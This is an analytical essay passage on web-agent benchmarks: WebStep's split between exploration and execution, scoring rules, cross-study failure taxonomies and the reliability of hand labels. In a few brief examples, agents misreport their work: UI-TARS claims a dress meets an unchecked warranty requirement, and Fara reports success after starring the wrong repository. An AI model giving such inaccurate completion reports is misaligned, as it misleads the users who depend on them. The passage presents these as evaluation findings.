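WebStep's generator picks a set of conditions, writes an instruction from a template, then fills the site with invented data so that exactly one item meets the conditions. A program replays a reference solution to confirm the task can be done. This setup removes most of the external failures found on live sites, such as outdated answers and captchas.

The generator also plants near-misses, called "hard negatives" in WebStep. These look like the right item in a list but differ in a detail visible only on their own pages. In one task, Priya Patel has sent several similar emails, including two near-misses, and the agent has to star the one whose body mentions "ProjectAlpha006".

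The reference solution has seven events: search for the sender, open and close each near-miss, open the right email, and star it. This is better understood as a careful route than as the shortest one, although the developers describe reference solutions as having minimal length. UI-TARS, a small agent from ByteDance, needed only three events. It searched for the keyword, starred the result and opened the starred folder.

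### Exploration success and execution success

WebStep splits a task at the "commit", the final action that completes it, such as starring an email or placing an order. Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the items whose pages the agent opened before its first commit, and let $e^*$ be the right item. Then

$$\text{exploration succeeds if } v_k = e^*, \qquad \text{execution success} = P(\text{task passes} \mid \text{exploration succeeds}).$$

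Exploration success therefore requires the agent to open the right item last, but not to compare it with the alternatives.

In one task, the agent has to search a team chat for "watching", find the message from Finley Clark and react to it with a fire emoji. Microsoft's Fara-7B opened messages from two other people and put the fire emoji on the second, which is an exploration failure. GUI-Owl, an agent from Alibaba, opened the right message but added a check mark, which is an execution failure. UI-TARS also reached the right message, but it kept adding and removing a thumbs-up until it ran out of time.

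The newest version of the study tests six agents, each with a budget of 50 turns:

| Agent | Total success | Exploration success | Execution success | Exploration × execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.6% |
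| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

Claude's small lead over GPT-5.4 may come from the harness, because Claude received a list of page elements along with its screenshots, while the other models received only screenshots.

The three small agents have similar overall scores but different strengths and weaknesses. UI-TARS's rate of finding the right item was 5.9 percentage points higher than GUI-Owl's, but its execution success was 4.7 points lower. WebStep concludes that UI-TARS is strong at exploring and weak at executing. That is plausible, but each agent's execution rate covers only the tasks on which it found the right item. If UI-TARS found the right item on some harder tasks, those tasks may also have been harder to finish. Its execution rate also depends heavily on the accommodation site, where it found the right listing in 51.1% of tasks but completed only 17.4%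 of those. That site accounts for about a third of its execution failures.

Most failed runs went wrong before the agent reached the right item. These exploration failures make up 79% to 86% of failures for the four weaker agents and about 61% for GPT-5.4 and Claude. This is consistent with Aghzal and colleagues' finding that execution is the bottleneck, because their execution category includes searching and filtering, while WebStep's begins only once the agent has found the right item.

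### Why the two rates once failed to multiply

If exploration succeeds with probability $P(E)$ and a run passes with probability $P(S)$, then

$$P(S) = P(E)\,P(S \mid E) + P(S \text{ and not } E).$$

The product of the exploration and execution success rates can therefore be lower than the total success rate only if some runs pass without exploration success. The gap is at most 0.7 points in the newest version of *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, but it was between 6.6 and 9.2 points in the April 2026 preprint. In that preprint, Fara-7B had an exploration success rate of 43.6% and an execution success rate of 55.7%. Their product is 24.3%, but the reported total was 31.4%. The 7.1-point difference corresponds to about 128 runs.

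Some runs pass without meeting the definition of exploration success. In one published example, UI-TARS opened a wrong email, searched for the keyword, and starred the right email directly from the results, so the last email it had opened was the wrong one.

But most of April's gap probably comes from a scoring rule called "safe pass". If an agent reaches the right item and has enough information to act but never takes the final action, WebStep still counts the run as a success. The developers introduced this rule partly because Fara-7B is trained to stop before entering personal or payment details. In one run, the model found the cheapest suitable condo in Seattle, went to the "Confirm and pay" page and stopped there.

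The results for individual sites suggest that April's headline total included safe passes, while its execution rate left them out. In that version, Fara's success rates on the ten sites average 21.9%, far below the headline 31.4%, and each equals the site's exploration rate times its execution rate. In the newest version, the site averages match the headline. Fara's success rate rose from 18.3% to 63.9% on the food delivery site and from 2.2% to 31.1% on the accommodation site, although its exploration rate barely changed on either. Both sites have tasks that end with an order or a booking. Average step counts are identical in both versions, so the developers probably rescored the same runs.

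The small remaining gap, about 13 of 1,800 runs for Qwen3.5 and 12 for UI-TARS, fits the definition better. Six of these runs for each model are on the housing site, where an agent can save a home from the results list without opening it. But the written definition is incomplete, because the scoring program must also credit some items that the agent never opened. On the mail site, every UI-TARS run that passed also counts as an exploration success, including the one in which the agent starred the email from the results.

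The safe-pass rule also makes the totals hard to compare with those of other benchmarks. In the newest results, Fara ended with the required final action in only 6% of accommodation tasks but passed 31.1% of them. It is reasonable to excuse an agent that declines to enter payment details, but the rule as written would also excuse one that forgot to press the button, which is a stopping error. The developers say the rule is meant to avoid penalising a purely mechanical failure in the last step, yet one of their examples of an execution failure is a click that missed the star button on the right page.

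### Where successful and failed runs part

WebStep's developers also compare successful and failed runs of the same task. Because the sites are deterministic, two runs in the same state face exactly the same situation. The branching point is the last state the runs share before they diverge. There are three kinds:

- At a wrong branch, the two runs take different actions, neither of which is the commit.
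- In a delayed commit, the successful run commits but the failed run does something else.
- In a premature commit, the failed run commits but the successful run keeps gathering information.

At wrong branches, every agent most often first diverged by opening an item's page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent). GUI-Owl diverged by filtering in 31% of cases, while Fara and UI-TARS diverged by searching in 30%. After missing the moment to commit, GPT-5.4 mostly opened more items (64% of its extra actions) or searched again (32%). For Fara and GUI-Owl, 48% of extra actions were moves between pages. Agents that committed too early had most often skipped opening an item or looking at other pages. GPT-5.4 and Claude skipped a search in only 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for the small agents.

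A failed run may have gone wrong somewhere other than the branching point. One agent may search by sender and another by keyword, and both choices can be sensible even if one run later fails for another reason. Opening a near-miss is particularly hard to call a mistake, since the reference solutions deliberately include that step. Only a re-run from the shared state with the other action, like Ma and colleagues' repair tests, would show whether the divergence caused the failure. The method also can't be applied when every agent fails a task, because there is no successful run to compare against.

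The results also depend on definitions. In the April version, GUI-Owl spent 65% of its extra actions on filtering, and 64% of the actions it skipped before committing prematurely were searches. Neither pattern appears in the newest version. The April version counted as a commit any action that changed something on the way to finishing the task, such as filling in a form, while the newest counts only the final step. Some of the samples also appear to be very small, since April's breakdown of what GUI-Owl skipped (64%, 27% and 9%) matches 7, 3 and 1 out of 11 after rounding.

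A related measure records whether an agent used each type of action that the reference solution uses. On the question-and-answer site, Claude used navigation 30 points more often than GPT-5.4 but opened items 6.7 points less often. The developers suggest training agents on the actions they use too rarely, but results from the shopping site show why this could be a mistake. Where the reference solution used a filter, GUI-Owl used one in 85% of tasks, and Claude and GPT-5.4 in only 21%. Yet GUI-Owl's exploration success on that site was only 13.3%, while Claude and GPT-5.4 were above 95%, evidently because they found products another way.

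### The effect of near-misses

Exploration success generally falls as the number of planted near-misses rises:

| Agent | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 93.6% | 87.9% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 76.4% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 51.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.6% | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.3% |
| Fara-7B | 60.5% | 64.1% | 41.9% | 32.8% |
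| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 59.4% | 43.6% | 34.5% | 32.3% |

When the number of near-misses rose from one to three, Fara's exploration success fell by about half and Claude's by less than a tenth. In a typical failure, UI-TARS was asked to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened a plausible dress, added it to the cart without scrolling down to check the warranty, and wrote that the dress met the requirement.

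The tasks in the "None" column have no near-misses because they name the item directly, but they can be hard in other ways, which is why Claude does better with one near-miss than with none. The same problem may affect the other columns, because tasks with different numbers of near-misses come from different templates. The "One" column also covers few tasks, since its percentages all fit a total of 78. For a cleaner test, the generator could create versions of the same task with zero, one, two and three near-misses.

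WebStep also reports that the agents perform similarly on easy tasks and differ on harder ones. Its results support the second claim better than the first. Exploration success already ranged from 58.6% to 95.1% when a list showed everything needed to identify the item. The range widened to 35.2% to 88.3% when the agent had to open items' pages.

### A stage is not a cause

The main limit of the split is that either kind of error can occur at either stage:

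| | Reasoning error | Interaction error |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration failure | UI-TARS adds a dress without checking its warranty. | Fara means to choose "TypeScript" in a language filter but clicks a "TypeScript" label beside a repository. |
| Execution failure | GUI-Owl finds Finley Clark's message and probably chooses the wrong emoji. | Fara finds the right repository but its click misses the star button. |

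The classification of the emoji case is only probable because the event record shows which emoji GUI-Owl added but not which one it was targeting. If a misplaced click added the wrong emoji, this was an interaction error.

In the TypeScript case, Fara had written down the right step, so its click on the label was an interaction error. Fara then sorted the unfiltered repositories, starred the top one and reported success. Continuing without the filter was a reasoning error if the page showed clearly enough that the filter was off. The developers classify the run as an exploration failure with correct execution, which is accurate by their definitions but leaves out the misplaced click that led to the failure.

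Search boxes can cause the same confusion. In a shopping task, Fara typed a second product's name without clearing the first, so the query began "Apple Deluxe MobilSamsung Essential Pot Set" and returned no results. This resembles the typing fault that Invariant Labs repaired in WebArena. Fara recovered and finished the task, but if it had given up, WebStep would have recorded an exploration failure, and a reader might have concluded that the agent was bad at planning a search.

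Adding the agent's written intentions to the record could separate many of these cases. WebStep's developers chose not to measure whether each action achieved its purpose, because clicks do not reveal what the agent intended and its written reasons may be unreliable. Their caution is reasonable, given the evidence that agents sometimes write one action and take another. But without a record of intentions, the benchmark cannot be used to answer the first of the two questions about a step, whether the intended step was right.

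### How closely the sites resemble live ones

According to its developers, WebStep's sites have no pages that load in stages, content that changes during a visit, personalised recommendations, third-party services, complicated logins or rich media. The data are synthetic, and the templates produce clearer requests than real users often do. Agents can click, type and scroll, but they cannot drag, use keyboard shortcuts or go directly to a URL.

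These omissions probably make interaction errors rarer than on live sites. Before releasing a site, the developers also test that nothing covers its controls and that it has no native dropdown menus. WebStep therefore measures the balance between exploration and execution failures on websites that are unusually easy to operate.

*WebForge* (2026) automatically generates test sites and adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays to them. Adding the same disturbances to WebStep would show whether they mostly stop agents from finding the right item or from acting on it.

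*Fara-1.5* offers some evidence that artificial sites resemble real ones in useful ways. It built replicas of four sites, including Apple's and GitHub's, and trained an agent on them. The agent's performance on the live sites improved, despite differences in layout, advertisements and loading times. This shows that skills learned on a replica can carry over to the real site, but not that agents fail in the same proportions on both. Testing that would require running the same agents on matching tasks on both versions of a site.

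## What published error breakdowns show and why they differ

Researchers who sort agents' failures by type get very different results. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) attributes 98% of one agent's failures to grounding. *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (Zhang, Pei and Papadakis, 2026) puts 60% to 74% of its labels under grounding or blocked interaction, depending on the application. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) puts about 7% of failures in the category that includes failed actions.

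| Study | Date | Agents | What the agent received | Failures | Labelling rule | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 2025 | Operator | Screenshots | About 116 | By hand, five categories | Filter and sorting, 57.7% |
| Hsu and colleagues | 2025 | Several, not named | Varied | 764 | By hand, seven themes | Groundedness, 40.2% |
| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | 2026 | Six | Screenshots (Claude also got a list of elements) | About 4,800 | Stage computed from event logs | Exploration, 61% to 86% |
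| *WebXSkill* | 2026 | GPT-5 with prepared skills | Accessibility tree and screenshots | About 47 | By hand, by the part a skill played | Reasoning after a skill had run, 38% |
| Rahman and colleagues | August 2026 | Ten | Screenshots (seven agents also got the accessibility tree) | 754 inspected runs | By hand, root cause | Grounding, for nine of the ten |
| Zhang, Pei and Papadakis | August 2026 | ReBug | Page structure and screenshots | 380 labels | By hand, one or more labels per run | Grounding or blocked interaction, 68% |
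| Gan and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Simplified page text | 102 | By hand, first consequential error | Scroll oscillation, 31% |
| Chen, Yi and colleagues | November 2026 | Four | Accessibility tree and screenshots | 604 | Earliest uncorrected error, labelled mostly by a model | Choosing the wrong item, 49% |

The entries in the last column describe different aspects of failure, so they don't contradict each other. "Filter and sorting" refers to a part of the page, "exploration" to a stage of the task, and "scroll oscillation" to a visible behaviour. An agent that scrolls past a price filter until its budget runs out could count towards all three. The table omits Aghzal and colleagues' supplied-plan experiment because it changed the plan instead of labelling failures.

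### What "grounding" covers

Even studies that use the same word can mean different things by it. Zhang, Pei and Papadakis come closest to the sense used here (acting on the right page element). Their agent, ReBug, reads a bug report about a web application, prepares any files it needs, and carries out the reported steps in a browser. They tested it on 667 reports about four open-source applications, and it succeeded about half the time. Two of the three researchers labelled the failed runs, using the agent's own summaries and the execution logs. Going by their percentages, 259 of the 380 labels were "element grounding or interaction blocked", which covers hidden elements, outdated references and pop-ups that cover a button.

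That figure is hard to trust, for a start because failed runs with no failure note went into this category by default. Zhang, Pei and Papadakis do not report how many there were. If $d$ of the 259 labels were defaults, the share among the remaining labels is

$$\frac{259 - d}{380 - d},$$

which is 57% if $d = 100$ and 33% if $d = 200$.

A bigger problem is that the scheme has no category for a wrong decision. The other seven labels cover actions the agent's tools do not support, four kinds of missing prerequisite, vague bug reports and exhausted budgets. If ReBug opened the wrong settings page and never recovered, an annotator would have had no suitable label for the run. Zhang, Pei and Papadakis conclude that failures came mainly from grounding "rather than incorrect high-level action selection", but annotators had no way to record incorrect action selection.

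Interaction errors were common in the logs. On average, about 87% of ReBug's actions executed, and a run had around 30 actions, so a typical run contained about four that did not. But half the runs still succeeded, so a failed action in a trajectory is not enough to explain why the run failed. ReBug also had to stop after three consecutive failures, which probably turned some recoverable interaction errors into failed runs.

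Chen, Yi and colleagues use "context grounding" differently, to mean matching what the user describes or sees to the right item on a website. An agent that clicks accurately on the wrong brand of tortillas has a context-grounding failure in their scheme but a reasoning error in the terms used here. Hsu and colleagues use "groundedness" to mean whether an answer matches the evidence. The "grounding" percentages in these papers measure different things, so averaging them would produce a meaningless number.

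### Share and rate

A failure share is a percentage of failed runs, while a failure rate is a percentage of all runs:

$$\text{failure rate for a category} = \text{share of failures in it} \times \text{share of all runs that fail}.$$

Suppose agent A fails 60% of its tasks and agent B fails 15% (the numbers are invented):

| | Tasks failed | Interaction errors, as a share of failures | Tasks lost to interaction errors |
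|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Agent B | 15% | 60% | 9% |

Interaction errors make up a larger share of B's failures than of the other agent's, but B loses less than a third as many tasks to them. The share is useful to a developer deciding what to fix next in B, but a user choosing between the two agents should compare the fraction of all tasks each one loses to interaction errors.

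EgoUseBench provides a real example. It tests requests that depend on what a user sees through smart glasses, such as "add these tortillas to my cart", on local copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. Chen, Yi and colleagues ran the same 200 tasks in three settings. In the first, the agent got complete written instructions and no video. In the second, it got the whole recording before it started. In the third, the video and any changes to the request arrived while it worked. These are the labelled failures of four models, GPT-6.1 Terra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B:

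| Category | What it covers | Written instructions | Recording in advance | Video during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Acting on a visual detail that the video contradicts | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Intent | Settling on an unclear item, or following an outdated request | 0 | 103 | 91 |
| Linking | Choosing a website item that conflicts with the request, or rejecting a suitable one | 74 | 111 | 112 |
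| State control | Invalid actions, unrecovered execution errors, or finding the target and not making the change | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| Verification | Errors about completion, such as undoing a correct result | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Labelled, out of all failures | | 82 of 130 | 262 of 336 | 260 of 341 |

Between the first setting and the third, linking errors rose from 74 to 112 in 800 runs but fell from 90% of labelled failures to 43%. Their share fell because the video created new ways to fail, especially by leaving it unclear which item the user meant, not because it helped the agents choose the right item. State control errors tripled in number, but their share barely changed (8.5% and 8.1%).

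Some of these increases come from incomplete labelling, since 203 of the 807 failures have no label and labelling is least complete in the first setting. If the unlabelled failures had the same mix as the labelled ones, linking errors would still have risen, from about 117 to about 147.

A category's share of failures can also mislead when nobody compares it with the successful runs. In *WebXSkill*, GPT-5 had a library of skills, each a prepared sequence of browser actions (such as searching for a product) that the agent runs with one command. It solved 69.5% of 154 WebArena tasks, leaving about 47 failures. In 38% of those failures, a skill ran correctly and the agent then went wrong. In another 36%, the agent used no skill.

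The second figure seems to suggest that agents fail because they ignore their skills. But the agent also used no skill in 26% of its successful runs. Reworking the published percentages into counts gives:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at least one skill | 79 | 30 | 72% |
| Used no skill | 28 | 17 | 62% |

With so few tasks, the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance. The agent may also have skipped the skills on tasks where none of them applied. "No skill used" does not identify the cause of a failure either, because an agent working without skills can misread a page or miss a button. The 38% is better evidence of reasoning errors, though a later click could also have failed in some of those runs.

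*WebXSkill* also reports an interaction error that did little harm. Only 52% of skill executions succeeded on WebArena's shop-administration site, compared with 96% on the shop itself. The most common fault was a final click that was meant to close a menu but landed on something unclickable. The earlier steps had worked, and the agent still completed 80% of the affected tasks.

### Do stronger models fail less by interaction and more by reasoning?

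Testing this claim requires errors from several models, labelled under one scheme, which most of the breakdowns in the table don't provide. Gan and colleagues and *WebXSkill* each cover one agent, as do Xue and colleagues' detailed figures, while Hsu and colleagues pool several agents without naming them. Comparing Operator's filter errors with GPT-5.5's scrolling errors would not isolate the effect of the model, because the benchmark, harness and error categories also differ.

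Rahman and colleagues did label ten agents in the same way. Their benchmark has 275 data-science tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, with a limit of 15 actions. Only about a tenth of the tasks use a web browser, so the evidence about web agents is indirect. Each failure is put down to grounding, the terminal, code or logic. Code and logic errors are mostly reasoning errors, and terminal failures could be either kind. In the table below, multiplying each share by the agent's overall failure rate gives the percentage of tasks lost:

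| Agent | Success rate | Grounding, share of failures | Grounding, tasks lost | Code and logic, share of failures | Code and logic, tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 0% | 97% | 97% | 2% | 2% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-4o as planner | 0.7% | 82% | 81% | 11% | 11% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 6.6% | 94% | 88% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.2% | 39% | 36% | 38% | 34% |
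| GPT-5 mini | 19.0% | 57% | 46% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 43% | 34% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 80% | 60% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 29.8% | 42% | 29% | 50% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 33% | 14% | 58% | 25% |

The weakest and strongest agents fit the claim. Agents that solved almost nothing failed mainly through grounding, and the best agent failed mainly through code and logic. The agents in between fit it less well. GPT-4o solved far more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but grounding accounted for twice as large a share of GPT-4o's failures.

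Reasoning errors can make up a larger share of failures even when they cause fewer tasks to fail. From GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, code and logic errors rose from 50% to 58% of failures, but the share of all tasks lost to them fell from 35% to 25%. Claude did better than GPT-5 on both reasoning and grounding, with the larger improvement in grounding. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of tasks lost to code and logic errors rose from 11% to 35%, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 writes worse code. An agent that can't open the terminal never gets to write a faulty script, so better grounding can expose reasoning errors that grounding failures had hidden.

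There are several reasons to be careful with these figures:

- The three agents at the top of the table received only screenshots, while the other seven also received the accessibility tree. This probably explains little of the gap, because most of the seven did only slightly worse without the tree (Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 56.7% to 50.6%).
- GPT-5's percentages fit a sample of only 60 runs, which gives its grounding share a margin of error of about 12 points. The difference between it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be chance.
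- Rahman and colleagues report inspecting 150 runs by the three screenshot-only agents. But GUI-Owl's breakdown has a category at 0.36%, and a single run out of 150 would already be 0.67%. Its percentages fit all 275 tasks, so at least some of the labels must come from runs outside the 150.

In a small test, they also told GPT-4o to work through the terminal whenever that was more direct, which should avoid many clicks. Its success rate went from 19.3% to 20.7%. This bears on what the grounding label means, because a larger gain would be expected if inaccurate clicks had been the main obstacle. However, the agent still had to open the terminal and type in the right window.

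EgoUseBench points the other way on shares. State control is the only category there likely to contain many interaction errors, and in the setting where video arrives during the run, six models have labels:

| Models | Success rates | State control, share of labelled failures | State control, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 75% to 87% | 12 of 75 (16%) | 2.0% |
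| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5-27B | 39% to 62.5% | 19 of 246 (8%) | 3.2% |

These failures made up twice as large a share of all failures for the stronger models as for the weaker ones but occurred at a lower rate, as with the invented agents A and B. The counts are small, and the state control category also includes cases where the agent found the right item but left an outdated one in the cart. Still, the result is a counterexample to any general rule that interaction errors make up a smaller share of failures as models improve. On this benchmark the main difficulty is working out what the user wants, and the stronger models were much better at that.

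*Where Did It Go Wrong?* also compares several models under one scheme, but it sorts failures by stage rather than by type of error, so it doesn't answer the question.

The most extreme figures may reflect the harness more than the model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed all 600 of its runs in EgoUseBench, and all 598 of its labelled failures were classified as state control. The harness required commands in a format that UI-TARS often got wrong, with action names that did not exist and invalid element numbers. Chen, Yi and colleagues therefore excluded it from their main analysis. Including it would have made state control the largest category, at 51% of labels instead of 8%. Yet the same model passed 37.1% of the tasks in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, on websites that were easy to operate. Its 98% grounding share on the desktop benchmark is probably not a fixed property of the model either.

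So the claim holds better for error rates across all tasks than for shares of failures. Stronger models usually fail fewer tasks because of interaction errors, partly because they fail fewer tasks overall. An agent that fails 13% of its tasks can fail at most 13% because of interaction errors. Whether reasoning errors make up a growing share of the remaining failures depends on which part of the task was harder to begin with.

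### The strongest agents of late 2026

Kerboua and colleagues tested some of the strongest agents available in November 2026, but they describe failures through examples instead of counting them by category. The examples include both reasoning and interaction errors. When asked to publish a page called "my summer vacation", Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the page did not exist and stopped, although other agents found and published it. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted frames from a video twelve times and still miscounted how often a rapper appeared holding a Sprite. In other runs, these agents had problems with outdated element references and blocked clicks.

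Some cases are as hard to classify as any in the older studies. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote six files on its own machine but did not finish creating them in the file-storage application, and it reported in its final answer that one was missing. Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered the details for a sales order from two applications, filled in the order in a third, and ran out of actions before saving it.

One thing they did count is how many failed runs used all 50 actions:

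| Harness | Failed runs | Used all 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent, eight models | 1,683 | 52.2% |
| Coding-agent harnesses, five models | 633 | 14.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 3.5% |

The models differ between the rows, so the harness is not the only cause. But "budget exhausted", if used as a failure category, would be dominant in the first row and almost absent in the last. The coding agents earned partial credit in 59.2% of their failures, so many of these runs made some progress before going wrong.

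Strong agents also produce few failures to break down. With written instructions, GPT-6.1 Terra failed 12 of the 200 EgoUseBench tasks. Chen, Yi and colleagues have labels for four of those failures, two for linking and two for state control. At a 6% failure rate, collecting 100 failures would take about 1,700 tasks.

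## How reliable hand labels are

Most of the breakdowns compared so far come from people reading trajectories and choosing a label for each. A different sample of failures or a different reader might have produced different percentages. Researchers can estimate some of these differences with simple arithmetic. Others, such as the effect of knowing how a run ended, are hard to measure, and researchers can only design their labelling to limit them.

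### Small and convenient samples

Suppose an annotator labels 50 randomly chosen failures and finds 15 interaction errors, or 30%. Another 50 failures by the same agent would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval estimates which true shares are compatible with the sample. For a share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ failures, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

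For 15 of 50, this gives a range of 19% to 44% for the agent's true share of interaction errors.

Gan and colleagues labelled twice as many failures, 102, but divided them among 16 categories. The interval for scroll oscillation (32 runs) is 23% to 41%, for premature answers (13 runs) 8% to 21%, and for incomplete forms (8 runs) 4% to 15%. Scroll oscillation is probably the most common label, but the order of the categories below it could easily change in another set of runs.

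The formula also assumes that the failures are independent random draws. Ten failures on the same broken date picker count as ten observations but provide little more information than one, which makes the interval too narrow.

Readers can't calculate an interval without knowing how many failures a study classified, and Xue and colleagues don't give that number for their breakdown of Operator's errors. Operator's success rate implies about 116 failures, but the two percentages they publish, 57.7% and 19.6%, fit a total of 97 (56 and 19 failures) and no other total up to 116. If they left the other 19 failures unclassified, filter and sorting errors could make up between 48% and 65% of the full set.

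No formula corrects for a convenience sample, such as one made up of short runs or runs from a single website. A sensible sampling design can also change what the percentages mean. For part of its dataset, *AgentRx* took five failures from each of nine kinds of task. This adds variety, but the percentages then describe an equal mix of the nine kinds, which may not resemble any agent's usual work.

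### One annotator or two

A larger sample doesn't help if the annotator keeps making the same mistake. Suppose 15% of an agent's failures are really interaction errors, and an annotator recognises 70% of those but also mistakes 10% of the reasoning errors for interaction errors. The reported share will be

$$0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.19.$$

The 19% estimate is wrong, and labelling more runs only narrows the interval around it. Nearly half of the runs labelled "interaction error" (8.5 of every 19) are mislabelled.

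A second annotator can reveal that the labels are unstable, though two people who share a misunderstanding will still agree. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 failures:

| | B: reasoning | B: interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reasoning | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A: interaction | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 runs, which sounds good. But both of them choose "reasoning" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

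$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 0.88 \times 0.87 + 0.12 \times 0.13 \approx 0.78,$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.31.$$

(The last figure uses unrounded values.) A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.31 is poor. It is low because the annotators seldom agreed on the rarer category, interaction errors. Of the 20 runs that at least one annotator put in that category, only 5 were put there by both.

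The two annotators would still publish almost identical breakdowns, with 12% and 13% interaction errors, so matching percentages are weak evidence that two teams label runs the same way.

Kappa depends on the mix of failures as well as on the annotators. If the annotators had agreed on "reasoning" 43 times and "interaction" 42 times, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. A study should publish the full table of how often each pair of labels occurred, because readers can't reconstruct it from either the 85% agreement or the kappa of 0.31.

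### Nine categories and a checklist

*AgentRx* reports one of the highest figures for agreement between annotators on the causes of failure. Three annotators read failed runs from three sources: a retail customer-service benchmark, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, and Magentic-One, a team of agents that includes a web-browsing agent. They marked every failure they saw, described each in their own words, and merged the descriptions into nine categories. A run's label is the category of its critical failure, the earliest one from which the agents do not recover.

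The table gives the results for the 44 Magentic-One runs. The last column applies the two-question test.

| Category | What it covers | Share | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Misreading a result, or using only part of it | 34.1% | Reasoning error |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy, captcha, login or paywall blocks a sound plan | 20.5% | Usually external failure |
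| Instruction or plan adherence | Right goal, but skipped or unnecessary steps | 18.2% | Usually reasoning error |
| Invention of new information | Relying on unsupported facts, or omitting relevant ones | 9.1% | Reasoning error |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Pursuing the wrong goal or breaking a key condition | 9.1% | Reasoning error |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user asks | 6.8% | External failure |
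| System failure | A service does not respond | 2.3% | External failure |
| Invalid invocation | A tool rejects a malformed command | 0% | Interaction error |
| Underspecified intent | Necessary information is missing, and the agent does not obtain it | 0% | Depends on whether the agent could have asked |

A checklist turns each definition into yes/no questions, which makes similar categories easier to tell apart. For an invalid invocation, the annotator asks whether the agent issued a concrete command, whether the tool explicitly reported an error in the command's form, and whether the main problem was instead a lost connection or an access block.

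To test agreement, three annotators independently labelled 30 runs from the three sources. Their pairwise kappas were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, which average 0.90 (the paper prints 0.89). The paper presents this as agreement on the category and gives no separate figure for agreement on the step.

If the 30 runs had the same mix of categories as the full set from those sources, chance agreement was about 18%, and each pair disagreed on only two or three runs. But the sample is small, so the Wilson interval for agreement on 27 of 30 runs is wide, from 74% to 97%, which corresponds to a kappa between roughly 0.7 and 0.96.

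That is good evidence that people can apply these nine categories consistently, but weaker evidence that they can separate reasoning errors from interaction errors. Only one category, "invalid invocation", corresponds to an interaction error, and none of the 125 runs from the three sources ended up with that label, so the test gives almost no evidence of how reliably people apply it. The category also requires an explicit error message, so a click that leaves the page unchanged and produces no such message has no obvious place in the scheme.

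Some published labels suggest how these cases were classified. In one run, the browsing agent "could not download a PDF file", and the annotators recorded a failure to follow instructions. In another, they marked 22 failures and described each of the first ten as the browsing agent not getting some piece of information, usually for a particular date. They labeled these as failures to follow instructions too. The agent may have ignored the date, or it may have tried to set it on a page that did not respond. Annotators can all agree on such a label without having identified the cause.

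Browsing runs are also harder to label than the other two kinds. The annotators found 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, or 6.7 per run on average, compared with about 1.3 for each of the other sources. Choosing the critical failure from so many candidates takes more judgment, but the published kappas pool all three sources, so they don't show how well annotators agreed on browsing runs alone.

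### Categories written after seeing the data

Building categories from observed failures avoids forcing those failures into a list that doesn't fit. But if the same runs are used to develop and test the categories, agreement will look better than it would on new runs. *AgentRx* partly avoided this by fixing its definitions before labelling 45 more runs from other sources to test whether the categories still fitted. However, its agreement study used runs from the sources that had shaped the categories.

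*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which agents carry out scientific research projects from the first idea to a written report. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 tasks, for a total of 800 runs. The taxonomy has 45 failure patterns under four root causes. Three experts independently labelled a sample of 50 runs, then added, merged or clarified categories, and repeated the process. In the fifth and final round, kappa reached 0.85.

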